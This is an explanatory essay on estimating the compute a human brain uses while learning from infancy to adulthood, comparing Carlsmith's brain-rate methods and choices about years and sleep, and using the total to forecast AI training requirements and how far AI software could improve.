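# Estimating the compute of human lifetime learning and using it to forecast how far AI software can improve

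## What the estimate measures and why forecasters use it

Lifetime learning compute is an estimate of how much computation a human brain does while a newborn grows into a competent adult. Forecasters of artificial intelligence treat it as the human counterpart of the computation that goes into training an AI model, and they compare the two. The sum behind it has only two factors. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity, and that the brain does the equivalent of a thousand trillion arithmetical operations in each of those seconds. In the notation of the field, where 1e15 stands for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros:

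1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Both factors are round numbers, and the first is a judgement, because a brain does not add and multiply numbers as a chip does. The figure of 1e15 is based on a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. It is a speed at which a computer could probably do what a brain does, given the right software.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so going from 1e24 to 1e28 is four OOMs, or a factor of 10,000. Several quantities in this subject are uncertain by whole OOMs, so forecasters mostly add and subtract OOMs and do not worry about a factor of two.

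Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train one model. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the computer game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP on Cotra's figures, more than any other training run of 2019 and about a tenth of the human total. Training efficiency is higher when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. If an old method needs 1e26 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 1e25, efficiency has risen by one OOM.

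Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer who uses 1e26 FLOP with software ten times as efficient as last year's has 1e27 FLOP of effective compute by last year's standard. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with physical compute growing roughly 4.2 times and algorithms becoming about 3 times more efficient. It also estimates that each thousandfold increase has produced a jump in ability as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. One OOM (a tenfold increase) of effective compute therefore corresponds to about a year of AI progress at the pace of the early 2020s, and three OOMs correspond to one such jump, or one "GPT".

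### From the brain's speed to a lifetime total

The first people to forecast AI by comparing computers with brains considered only speed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina because, like computer vision programs, it detects edges and motion. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that this takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that it needs 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier started from much the same point but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave only 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth as much. He then used the falling price of computing to predict when computers would reach these speeds. Using the earlier figure, he predicted that a $10,000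 computer would be as fast as a brain by about 2020 or 2030, and Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, again expected the hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made similar arguments. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), each of them predicted in about 2000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, would arrive in the late 2020s.

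Comparing the speeds of computers and brains gives the date at which a computer could run a program as demanding as a brain, but not how anyone would get the program. Moravec thought that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, so the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware. Machine learning allows a more definite forecast, because developers now produce the program by training, and a forecaster can try to estimate how many FLOP the training takes. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made that estimate the centre of her forecast. She compared the brain's speed to the energy a living thing uses from day to day, and the brain's total computation over a lifetime to the energy it takes to make a living thing.

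Cotra wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when that much would become affordable as methods and chips improved. The lifetime anchor, one of her six hypotheses about the compute required, is the hypothesis that AI algorithms are about as efficient as human learning, so the requirement should be somewhere near the amount of computation a child's brain does on the way to adulthood. She set the median at about 1e27 FLOP, which she described as "somewhat arbitrarily" 3 OOMs above the lifetime estimate of 1e24. It rose to about 1e28 once she had discounted amounts that companies could already afford. This was still the lowest median of the six. The highest, about 1e41, came from adding up the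 computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, and her overall median for transformative AI was 2050.

Later models set the requirement in the same way and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 when he built it, and with newer data it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, predicts 2034. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which reports these dates, judges the record of brain-based forecasting surprisingly good. That seems a little generous to Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. The late-2020s predictions cannot be checked yet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* itself extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured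 by the evaluation group METR, instead of using the brain to set the AGI requirement, on the ground that by 2025 such trends were better evidence than any comparison with the brain.

### From arrival dates to room for improvement

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the same total to estimate how far AI software can improve. It compares 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime with 1e29 FLOP for training GPT-6, which did not exist when the paper came out. The 1e29 figure is an extrapolation that assumes training compute grows as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each FLOP of such a model were as useful as a FLOP in a human brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computation as a person to become equally capable, which would make AI training 5 orders of magnitude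 (OOMs) less efficient than human learning. Because people do learn with the smaller amount of computation, Forethought infers that AI software can improve by at least 5 OOMs.

A low lifetime total leads to opposite conclusions in the two uses. In Cotra's forecast, it means transformative AI takes less compute to train and arrives sooner. It also implies, in Forethought's analysis, that present AI training is more wasteful and that better software has more to gain. Suppose the true total were 1e22 FLOP instead of 1e24. Cotra's lifetime anchor originally added 3 OOMs to this total, so the training requirement would fall from 1e27 to 1e25 FLOP, and effective compute growing tenfold a year would reach it two years sooner. The gap between the lifetime total and GPT-6's training compute would widen from 5 OOMs to 7, which would leave about two more years' worth of software progress available once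 that model exists. Readers who adopt a "conservative" figure for the brain therefore need to know which use it was meant for, because it will be bold for the other.

The second use requires an estimate of AI training compute that isn't derived from the brain estimate. If a forecaster used Cotra's rule and set training compute 3 OOMs above the lifetime total, the gap would be 3 OOMs whatever the lifetime total was, because the forecaster had assumed that gap from the start. Forethought avoids this by basing its AI figure on trends in how much compute developers can obtain. Those are forecasts of supply, and how much compute a human-level system will need remains a separate uncertainty.

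### Why the limits matter to an intelligence explosion

Forethought is interested in the gap because a software intelligence explosion may be possible. This would be a period in which AI improves AI software ever faster while the stock of chips stays the same. "Software" here includes learning algorithms, training data and everything developers do to improve a finished model's performance. Davidson and colleagues expect this feedback loop to start before the ones in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. Software work is entirely virtual, and training a new model takes about three months, whereas building a new chip factory takes years.

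The forecast starts from ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), Forethought's term for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. Full automation could mean anything from one adequate substitute per researcher to a million brilliant ones, so Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines ASARA as able to replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This multiplies the research labour by 900. The labour produces better software, which provides more and better research labour, and the cycle repeats.

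With the chips fixed, effective compute can grow only as fast as software efficiency, which has a ceiling. For example, no software will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top human expert. Davidson and Houlden use "effective limits" for the level beyond which AI software cannot practically become more efficient. The distance to that level, measured in OOMs, can be called "software headroom".

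The headroom caps the total gain from the explosion. With 3 OOMs left, software alone could deliver about one more GPT-sized jump, and with 12 OOMs about four. The headroom also affects the explosion's top speed. Whether progress accelerates at all after ASARA depends on the returns to software research, which are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If returns are above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Davidson and Houlden assume in their model that returns shrink as software approaches its limits and reach zero at them. When the limits are far away, returns stay above one for longer, and progress has time to reach a higher speed before it slows. Distant limits cannot start an explosion if returns are too low from the outset, and regulation or the difficulty of the research could stop one long before software nears its limits.

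### The calculation as one formula

Human learning is a point on the way to the limits, and nobody has shown that it is the end. A person spends much of life on things other than study, and evolution had to build the brain out of slow cells inside a skull. Forethought therefore adds a further allowance for what software might gain after it has caught up with human learning. The whole chain of reasoning then fits on one line:

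headroom in OOMs = log10(AI training compute) − log10(lifetime learning compute) + OOMs available beyond the brain

The log10 of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so log10(1e24) is 24. For GPT-6, the first two terms give 29 − 24 = 5. The allowance beyond the brain adds 4 to 10 OOMs, for a total of 9 to 15, and Forethought quotes the midpoint of about 12. Davidson and Houlden assume that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, so their difference is 28 − 24 = 4. They widen this to between 2 and 6 because both figures are uncertain, and adding the same allowance gives 6 to 16 OOMs. The subtraction is valid only if a trained AI and a human brain do equally useful work per FLOP, which both papers state as an assumption. If the AI did less useful work per FLOP, its training would be further behind human learning than the formula implies.

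The lifetime term is the sum log10(brain rate) + log10(seconds of learning), which in the standard case is 15 + 9. An error in either part therefore changes the headroom by the same amount in the opposite direction. Using a brain rate ten times too low overstates the headroom by one order of magnitude, while halving the years of learning adds only 0.3.

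## Choosing a figure for the brain's operations per second

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the source of the brain rate that Cotra used. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on what speed would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. His training is in philosophy, not neuroscience, and he describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. He concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

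He used four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's cells and the signals between them. The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up. The limit method derives a ceiling from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method works from the amount of information the brain moves around. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same research, gives these results:

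| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, spikes and models of neurons | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Limit | Minimum energy needed to erase a bit | At most 1e19 to 7e21 |
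| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | 1e14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, so that method's range of 1e13 to 1e17 matters most for the lifetime total.

### What "enough" means

A computing speed that is enough to match a brain is a different quantity from the number of operations the brain performs per second. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the work of the steel, though a better design might need far fewer. There is still no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

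Mistaking a sufficient speed for an operation count can make the estimate of the brain's rate far too high. There is no obvious place to stop counting what the brain does, since every molecule in it is moving. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take 1e18 FLOP/s at the level of spiking neurons and 1e43 FLOP/s at the level of single molecules. Over a billion seconds, 1e43 FLOP/s comes to 1e52 FLOP. Training GPT-6 with Forethought's 1e29 FLOP would then be 23 OOMs more efficient than human learning, which is absurd. Most of that molecular motion makes no difference to what a person learns or does. As Carlsmith points out, a system such as a hurricane can take a lot of compute to predict without being able to do the work of the computer that predicts it.

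If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, 1e13 might also be enough with software better than the brain's, so 1e15 is not a minimum speed and a lifetime total of 1e24 is not a minimum for training an AI. However, Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. The sufficient speed would then be close to the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate Christiano's claim.

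His conclusion also makes the large assumption that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

### Counting synapses and spikes

A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre that branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can release a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the weight of the synapse. Carlsmith assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. If so, a model that reproduces these signals can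 leave out most of the biology.

The calculation starts with the number of synapses. Most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain.

The average firing rate is harder to establish. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates of the brain's computing power used average rates of 10 or 100. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and even these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

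The energy used by each spike provides a useful check on estimates of how often neurons fire. In a 2003 calculation that Carlsmith relies on, Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second each, or 0.94 using a deliberately low figure for the energy per spike. At 1.8 spikes a second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. The research group AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence to estimate 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, partly because Lennie regarded 0.94 as an overestimate.

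The last number is the FLOP needed for each spike arriving at a synapse. In the simplest model, the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic is probably precise enough, since studies mostly find that synapses store only a few bits. The effect of a real spike also rises and fades over time, and Sarpeshkar (2010) budgeted 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith takes 100 FLOP as his upper figure, to leave room for other details that simple models omit.

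Multiplying the three numbers gives:

- Low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- Middle: 3e14 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP ≈ 1e15 FLOP/s
- High: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

The middle line uses a value about halfway along each input's range in OOMs. Using AI Impacts' upper rate of 2 spikes a second would only double the high figure. An average of 10 spikes a second would raise it tenfold, but that average is only possible if Lennie's energy calculation is wrong by one or two OOMs.

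A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. This might look like a negligible cost, because there are at least 1,000 synapses for every neuron. However, a synapse in this calculation costs something only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less, whereas a simulation may update every neuron 1,000 times a second. The cost then depends on how detailed a model of the neuron it uses:

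| Model of a neuron | Cost of one neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a simple function common in AI networks | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's model of spiking | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of currents through the cell membrane | 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds | 1e17 |
| Seven-layer neural network that imitates one cortical neuron | 1e7 FLOP per millisecond | 1e21 |

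Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, so he uses 1e13 to 1e17 for firing decisions too. This range matches the one for synapses only because he set aside the last row of the table, so the match is not independent confirmation. Simpler models have had some success at predicting when neurons fire. In one review he cites, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into cells in a dish, which bypasses any processing in the cell's branches. It is also unclear how accurate a model needs to be, because neuroscientists do not know what most circuits in the brain are for.

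### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Moravec's figure of 1e9 calculations a second is based on only two of the retina's tasks, detecting edges and detecting motion. The retina also anticipates the movement of objects, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of its output cells would need something like 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith is very unsure of this estimate, which depends on image size and on how the networks would scale up to a million output cells.

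The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up both starting figures by these factors gives 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, which is too wide a range to use for correcting the mechanistic estimate. Moravec left out some of what the retina does, while the neural networks may use far more computation than the retina's work requires.

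The visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, offers another comparison. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network would need 1e10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and that people use 1% of the visual cortex for the task. The visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

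- 1e12 ÷ 0.001 = 1e15 FLOP/s
- 1e12 ÷ 0.0001 = 1e16 FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". They are mainly useful for checking the top of the mechanistic range. Even if the network needed 1,000 times as much compute to match a person, and people used only 1% of the primary visual cortex for the task, the result would be at most 3e17 FLOP/s. He treats this as weak evidence that 1e17 FLOP/s is not much too low.

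### Energy limits and communication

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for about 7e21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erased a single bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform 7e21 FLOP/s. Assuming eight-bit operations lowers the figure to about 1e21, and assuming the multiplication circuits used in current chips lowers it to about 1e19.

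The argument does not give a firm ceiling, because the brain does not have to erase bits in the way a chip does, and in theory a machine can carry out very complicated computations with very few erasures. Several experts nevertheless told Carlsmith that the speed needed to match the brain is far below the limit. He judges that matching the brain is unlikely to require more than 1e21 FLOP/s, based on their confidence and the lower results from other methods, as well as on the physics.

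The two communication estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. Christiano roughly estimated how much information the brain can move around and found that a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could move at least as much. If the brain's computing power is also no greater than the chip's, 1e14 FLOP/s would be enough. AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a network connection, which gives 2e13 to 6e14 steps a second. Eight of the fastest supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and a brain with the same ratio would perform 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

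AI Impacts' calculation uses the same synapse and spike counts as the mechanistic method, but replaces 1 to 100 FLOP per spike with 500 to 600, so it provides little check on the spike count. It also assumes that engineering and evolution would produce a similar balance between moving information and processing it. Carlsmith did not check either communication estimate in detail.

### Reasons for a lower figure

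Carlsmith finds the arguments for going below his range more persuasive than those for going above it. One argument for going lower is that many neurons may be doing the same work, or working together in a simple way. For example, about 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce the rhythms that control its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, varying the cell properties and synapse strengths, and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms. A computer could probably generate the rhythm without modelling the neurons. If much of the human brain is like this, counting compute for every synapse overestimates how much is needed.

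Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, warned that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models cannot do. The examples may be unrepresentative too, because neuroscientists have had the most success with the circuits that are easiest to model.

The brain also evolved under constraints that programmers do not face. It had to grow from a small genome and run on little energy, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch.

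Some experts argue that the brain needs relatively little computation because neurons and people put out little information. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist, estimated that human movements convey only about 10 to 40 bits a second, and suggested that people overrate how sophisticated their behavior is. But a short output can take a lot of computation to produce. Finding the prime factors of one number about 800 bits long took the equivalent of roughly 900 years on a single processor core. Carlsmith suspects that the argument may be a good one, but nobody had shown him how to turn it into an estimate in FLOP/s.

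A forecaster who lowers the brain rate for these reasons risks counting the same inefficiency twice. Suppose the forecaster uses 1e13 FLOP/s instead of 1e15 to account for redundant neurons. The gap between AI training and human learning then grows by 2 OOMs. If the forecaster's allowance for improvement beyond the brain also includes removing redundancy, those 2 OOMs appear in the headroom twice.

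### Dendrites and other reasons for a higher figure

The largest uncertainty about what makes a neuron fire concerns its dendrites, the branches that receive most incoming signals. Dendrites can combine their inputs in complicated ways and even generate their own spikes, but simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of measurements in living animals, the dendrites had five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

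Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that processing in a neuron's dendrites adds little computation because dendrites branch like a tree. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and he allows 10 more for the step that turns the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply such a step before passing the result to the cell body, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11 more per branch. A tree cannot have more of these branches than inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

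That limit holds if the model already uses compute for every input at every time-step. In the mechanistic estimate, an input uses compute only when a spike arrives, so a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second needs 1,000 FLOP/s. If the neuron also had 100 dendritic branches, each needing one FLOP every millisecond, they would add 100,000 FLOP/s and make the total about 100 times as large. The tree argument therefore supports the range of 1e13 to 1e17 less strongly than it first appears to, unless a model can work with less frequent branch updates.

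The seven-layer network in the table of neuron models is the best evidence for a very high figure. Beniaguev and colleagues trained it in 2020 to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. It needed about 2e10 FLOP/s, or 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so that receptor seems to be the main reason the neuron's behaviour is hard to reproduce.

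Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on this result. A more thorough search might find a smaller network, as the researchers themselves expected. They also required very precise predictions of both voltage and spike timing, and a brain may not need such precision. The researchers proposed testing whether a real neuron could be taught a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If it could, that would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than simple models allow, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

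Brain cells also communicate by means other than ordinary spikes, but these probably add less to the compute budget. Neurons release slow-acting chemicals called neuropeptides, but releasing a single packet may take about 400 spikes, and they affect whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most roughly double the budget if each took as much compute to model as a neuron. By one estimate, a glial cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The electric fields around active neurons shift the voltage of neighbouring cells by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire.

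Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss. A model might have to update them every millisecond, about 1,000 times as often as a synapse that receives one spike a second. They could account for most of the compute unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out of the estimate mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

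### Whether to count idle synapses

Forecasters who agree about the biology can still reach different figures if they disagree about whether to count operations for idle synapses. For a brain with 2e14 synapses and an average of one spike a second, counting one operation for each spike that arrives gives 2e14 operations a second. But many AI chips multiply whole grids of numbers, including the zeros. If a computer had to process every synapse 100 times a second, whether or not a spike arrived, it would need 2e16 FLOP/s for the same brain. At 1,000 times a second, it would need 2e17 FLOP/s.

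Carlsmith does not count operations for idle synapses. He regards multiplying by zero as an engineering problem that new chip designs may solve. This is reasonable for estimating what speed would be enough on suitable hardware, but less suitable for comparison with AI training, where the FLOP total usually includes multiplications by zero. A forecaster who wants to count the brain's operations the same way as AI training might use about 1e16 FLOP/s, which raises the lifetime total from 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP.

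The choice also affects how to interpret the gap between AI and human learning. If the brain's total leaves out idle connections and the AI's total includes them, part of the gap reflects the brain's ability to skip unnecessary work. Developers might need new chips to copy that ability. If so, better software could not close the whole gap with the existing stock of chips.

### Whether the rate covers learning

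The lifetime total must include the compute for learning as well as acting. An AI developer uses compute both to run the model during training and to adjust its weights based on the results. A figure for the brain that covered only the equivalent of running the model would leave out part of the human total. The functional estimates have this weakness because the networks they use, which imitate the retina or classify images, have fixed weights after training.

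Carlsmith includes learning in his mechanistic budget, because learning a new task is something the brain can do. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, so he considers how much compute different rules would need. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, which might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual method in AI, works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. On his figures, it needs about twice as much compute as running the network without learning, so it would add only 0.3 OOMs. Stefano Fusi and Marcus Benna proposed a more elaborate synapse in 2016, with several internal variables that change at different speeds. This helps it learn new things without quickly losing old ones, and might need 2 to 30 times as much compute as a synapse with a single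 weight.

Many of the physical changes involved in learning are slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines on dendrites disappeared and formed over two weeks. Even if modelling each such change took many operations, the changes would happen too rarely to add much to the total. Energy use also suggests that learning adds only a modest amount of computation. Lennie's figures imply that more than half of the energy in the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling, so if computation followed energy use, learning could at most double the total. But a slow change can depend on chemical processes that a model must update often, and some processes take a lot of computation to simulate even though they use little energy.

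Several experts accepted an estimate of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same range Carlsmith uses for the immediate effect of a spike. Others were open to much higher figures. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a cell. The brain has many more ion channels than synapses, so learning could then require far more compute than any estimate based on synapses alone.

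The usual figure of 1e15 FLOP/s allows for a fairly simple kind of learning. Synapses receive about 1e14 spikes per second, taking the middle of the range, which leaves 10 FLOP for each spike. One addition and a Hebbian update fit within that, provided the neuron model takes very little compute. Izhikevich's neuron model alone would use the entire 1e15 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar's estimate for a synapse is at least 50 FLOP per spike, including 10 for learning, which would take 5e15 FLOP/s. Using that figure for a whole lifetime would raise the total by 0.7 OOMs.

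## Choosing which hours of a life to count

The brain's compute per second is uncertain by about four OOMs, but the number of seconds to multiply it by is much less uncertain. A year has about 3.16e7 seconds, and counting 16 years instead of 32 lowers the total by only 0.3 OOMs. Excluding most of those seconds, because the person was asleep, playing or studying something irrelevant, changes the total more.

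The seconds counted here are seconds of experience, which need not match clock time. A computer simulating a brain at ten times normal speed would go through 30 years of experience in three years and use the same number of FLOP. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, calculates that because AlphaStar's training took 14 days and 1e23 FLOP, the same hardware would need 140 days for 1e24 FLOP. Fitting 30 years of experience into 140 days means about 80 seconds of experience per second of clock time, provided the work can be split among chips as easily as AlphaStar's was.

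### When to stop counting

Cotra ends the count at about age 32, assuming without measurement that productivity peaks then. Davidson and Houlden use 30 years and round up to the same 1e9 seconds, and the rounding adds 0.02 OOMs. Cotra points out that the count could instead begin at conception, when the genetic code starts building a brain, but the extra nine months would add only about 2%.

| Count stops at | Seconds | Change from 1e9, in OOMs | AI that it suits |
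|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 4.7e8 | −0.32 | AI that matches a gifted teenager at one skill |
| 18 years | 5.7e8 | −0.25 | AI with the general abilities of a new adult |
| 25 years | 7.9e8 | −0.10 | AI that could start in a graduate job |
| 30 years | 9.5e8 | −0.02 | AI that matches an expert researcher |

The right end point depends on the AI in the comparison. ASARA has to replace the researchers at an AI company, who have usually had a long education and some years of practice, so about 30 years is reasonable. For AI that does ordinary office work, 18 or 25 years would be enough. Comparing a school-leaver's 18 years with the training of an AI that can do expert research makes human learning look about 0.25 OOMs more efficient than it is, which is equivalent to about three months of AI progress at the recent pace.

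Byrnes considers 30 years "way overkill" for transformative AI. He points out that the smartest 15-year-olds are much better programmers than most adults, and that even they did not spend every minute learning efficiently. He expects the correction to be less than one order of magnitude, and stopping at age 15 lowers the total by only 0.32 orders of magnitude.

Even one of the teenagers in his example, programming expertly at 15, is enough to show that a human brain can learn the skill in 4.7e8 seconds, which is relevant to how efficient learning can be. The example doesn't show that 15 years is typical, since most 15-year-olds cannot program at all. Programming is also only part of what an AI researcher does, and choosing which experiments to run may take longer to learn.

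Some of the years between 18 and 32 may reflect how careers work more than how long learning takes. Schools and universities move students along by age, and a researcher may have to wait for a post or a budget before producing much. A forecaster who accepts this argument can use 25 years without changing anything important.

### Whether to count sleep

An adult who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for two-thirds of the day, so leaving out sleep multiplies the total by 0.67, which lowers it by 0.18 OOMs. Children sleep more. If a person averaged ten hours of sleep a day until age 18, they would be awake for 58% of those years, and leaving out sleep would lower the total by 0.23 OOMs.

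The argument for leaving out sleep is that a sleeping person takes in almost no new information. On this view, hours asleep are like hours when a developer's chips sit idle, which nobody counts toward the FLOP of a training run.

But neurons keep firing during sleep, and many neuroscientists think that the brain replays some of the day's patterns of activity and that this makes memories last longer, a process called consolidation. Similarly, AI developers may train a network on the same examples several times. The repeated passes add no new data, but they use compute, and developers include them in the total. If sleep has a similar function in human learning, the human total should include it too.

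Evidence that people forget less while asleep goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied how quickly people forget nonsense syllables. *Memory for Semantically Related and Unrelated Declarative Information* recounts an 1885 result that he found hard to believe. Only 2.1% of the material was lost between 8.8 hours and one day after learning, but three times as much was lost over the next 24 hours. Forgetting usually slows with time, yet the hourly loss was almost twice as high in the later period. Ebbinghaus noticed that sleep took up much of the earlier period but rejected it as the explanation.

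Forty years later, Jenkins and Dallenbach found in an experiment that people remembered more after sleeping than after the same length of time awake. They thought people forget because new experiences interfere with old ones, and that sleep helps by preventing new experiences, not by strengthening memories. If that is the whole explanation, a forecaster has little reason to count sleep as learning, because it only protects what a person has already learned.

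One way to test the interference account is to let people sleep and then keep them awake for a day before testing them. The researchers behind *To Sleep, to Strive, or Both* did this, with about 75 people in each of the comparisons below:

- People who slept in the first 12 hours after training and then spent 12 hours awake recalled less than people who took the test at 12 hours, after sleeping (t = 3.43, p = 0.001). Waking life did wear their memories down.
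- They still recalled more than people who took the test after 12 hours awake with no sleep (t = 2.00, p = 0.05).

Both groups in the last comparison had spent 12 hours awake, and the sleepers had waited twice as long for their test. If sleep had only postponed the interference, the sleepers should have had no advantage. Their advantage suggests that sleep does something to the memories, although a p-value of 0.05 is at the edge of what researchers conventionally accept. A night's sleep also seemed to stop the loss in people who had first spent 12 hours awake. Their recall at 24 hours was slightly higher than that of people tested at the end of the waking day.

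The benefit has since held up in a larger body of work. In *Better late than never*, a preregistered online study, Petzka, Zika and colleagues (2023) tested memory for single items as well as for associations between items, because earlier evidence was clearer for associations. Sleep improved retention of both by similar amounts, whether people slept soon after learning or only after a long time awake.

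In most overnight experiments, the people who sleep learn and are tested at different times of day from the people who stay awake, so alertness could account for some of the difference between the groups. *Resurrected memories* found no difference in sleepiness between its groups, and 16 people in the waking group who happened to nap showed a benefit similar to that of a night's sleep. The paper still accepts that an overnight study cannot completely rule out time of day as an explanation.

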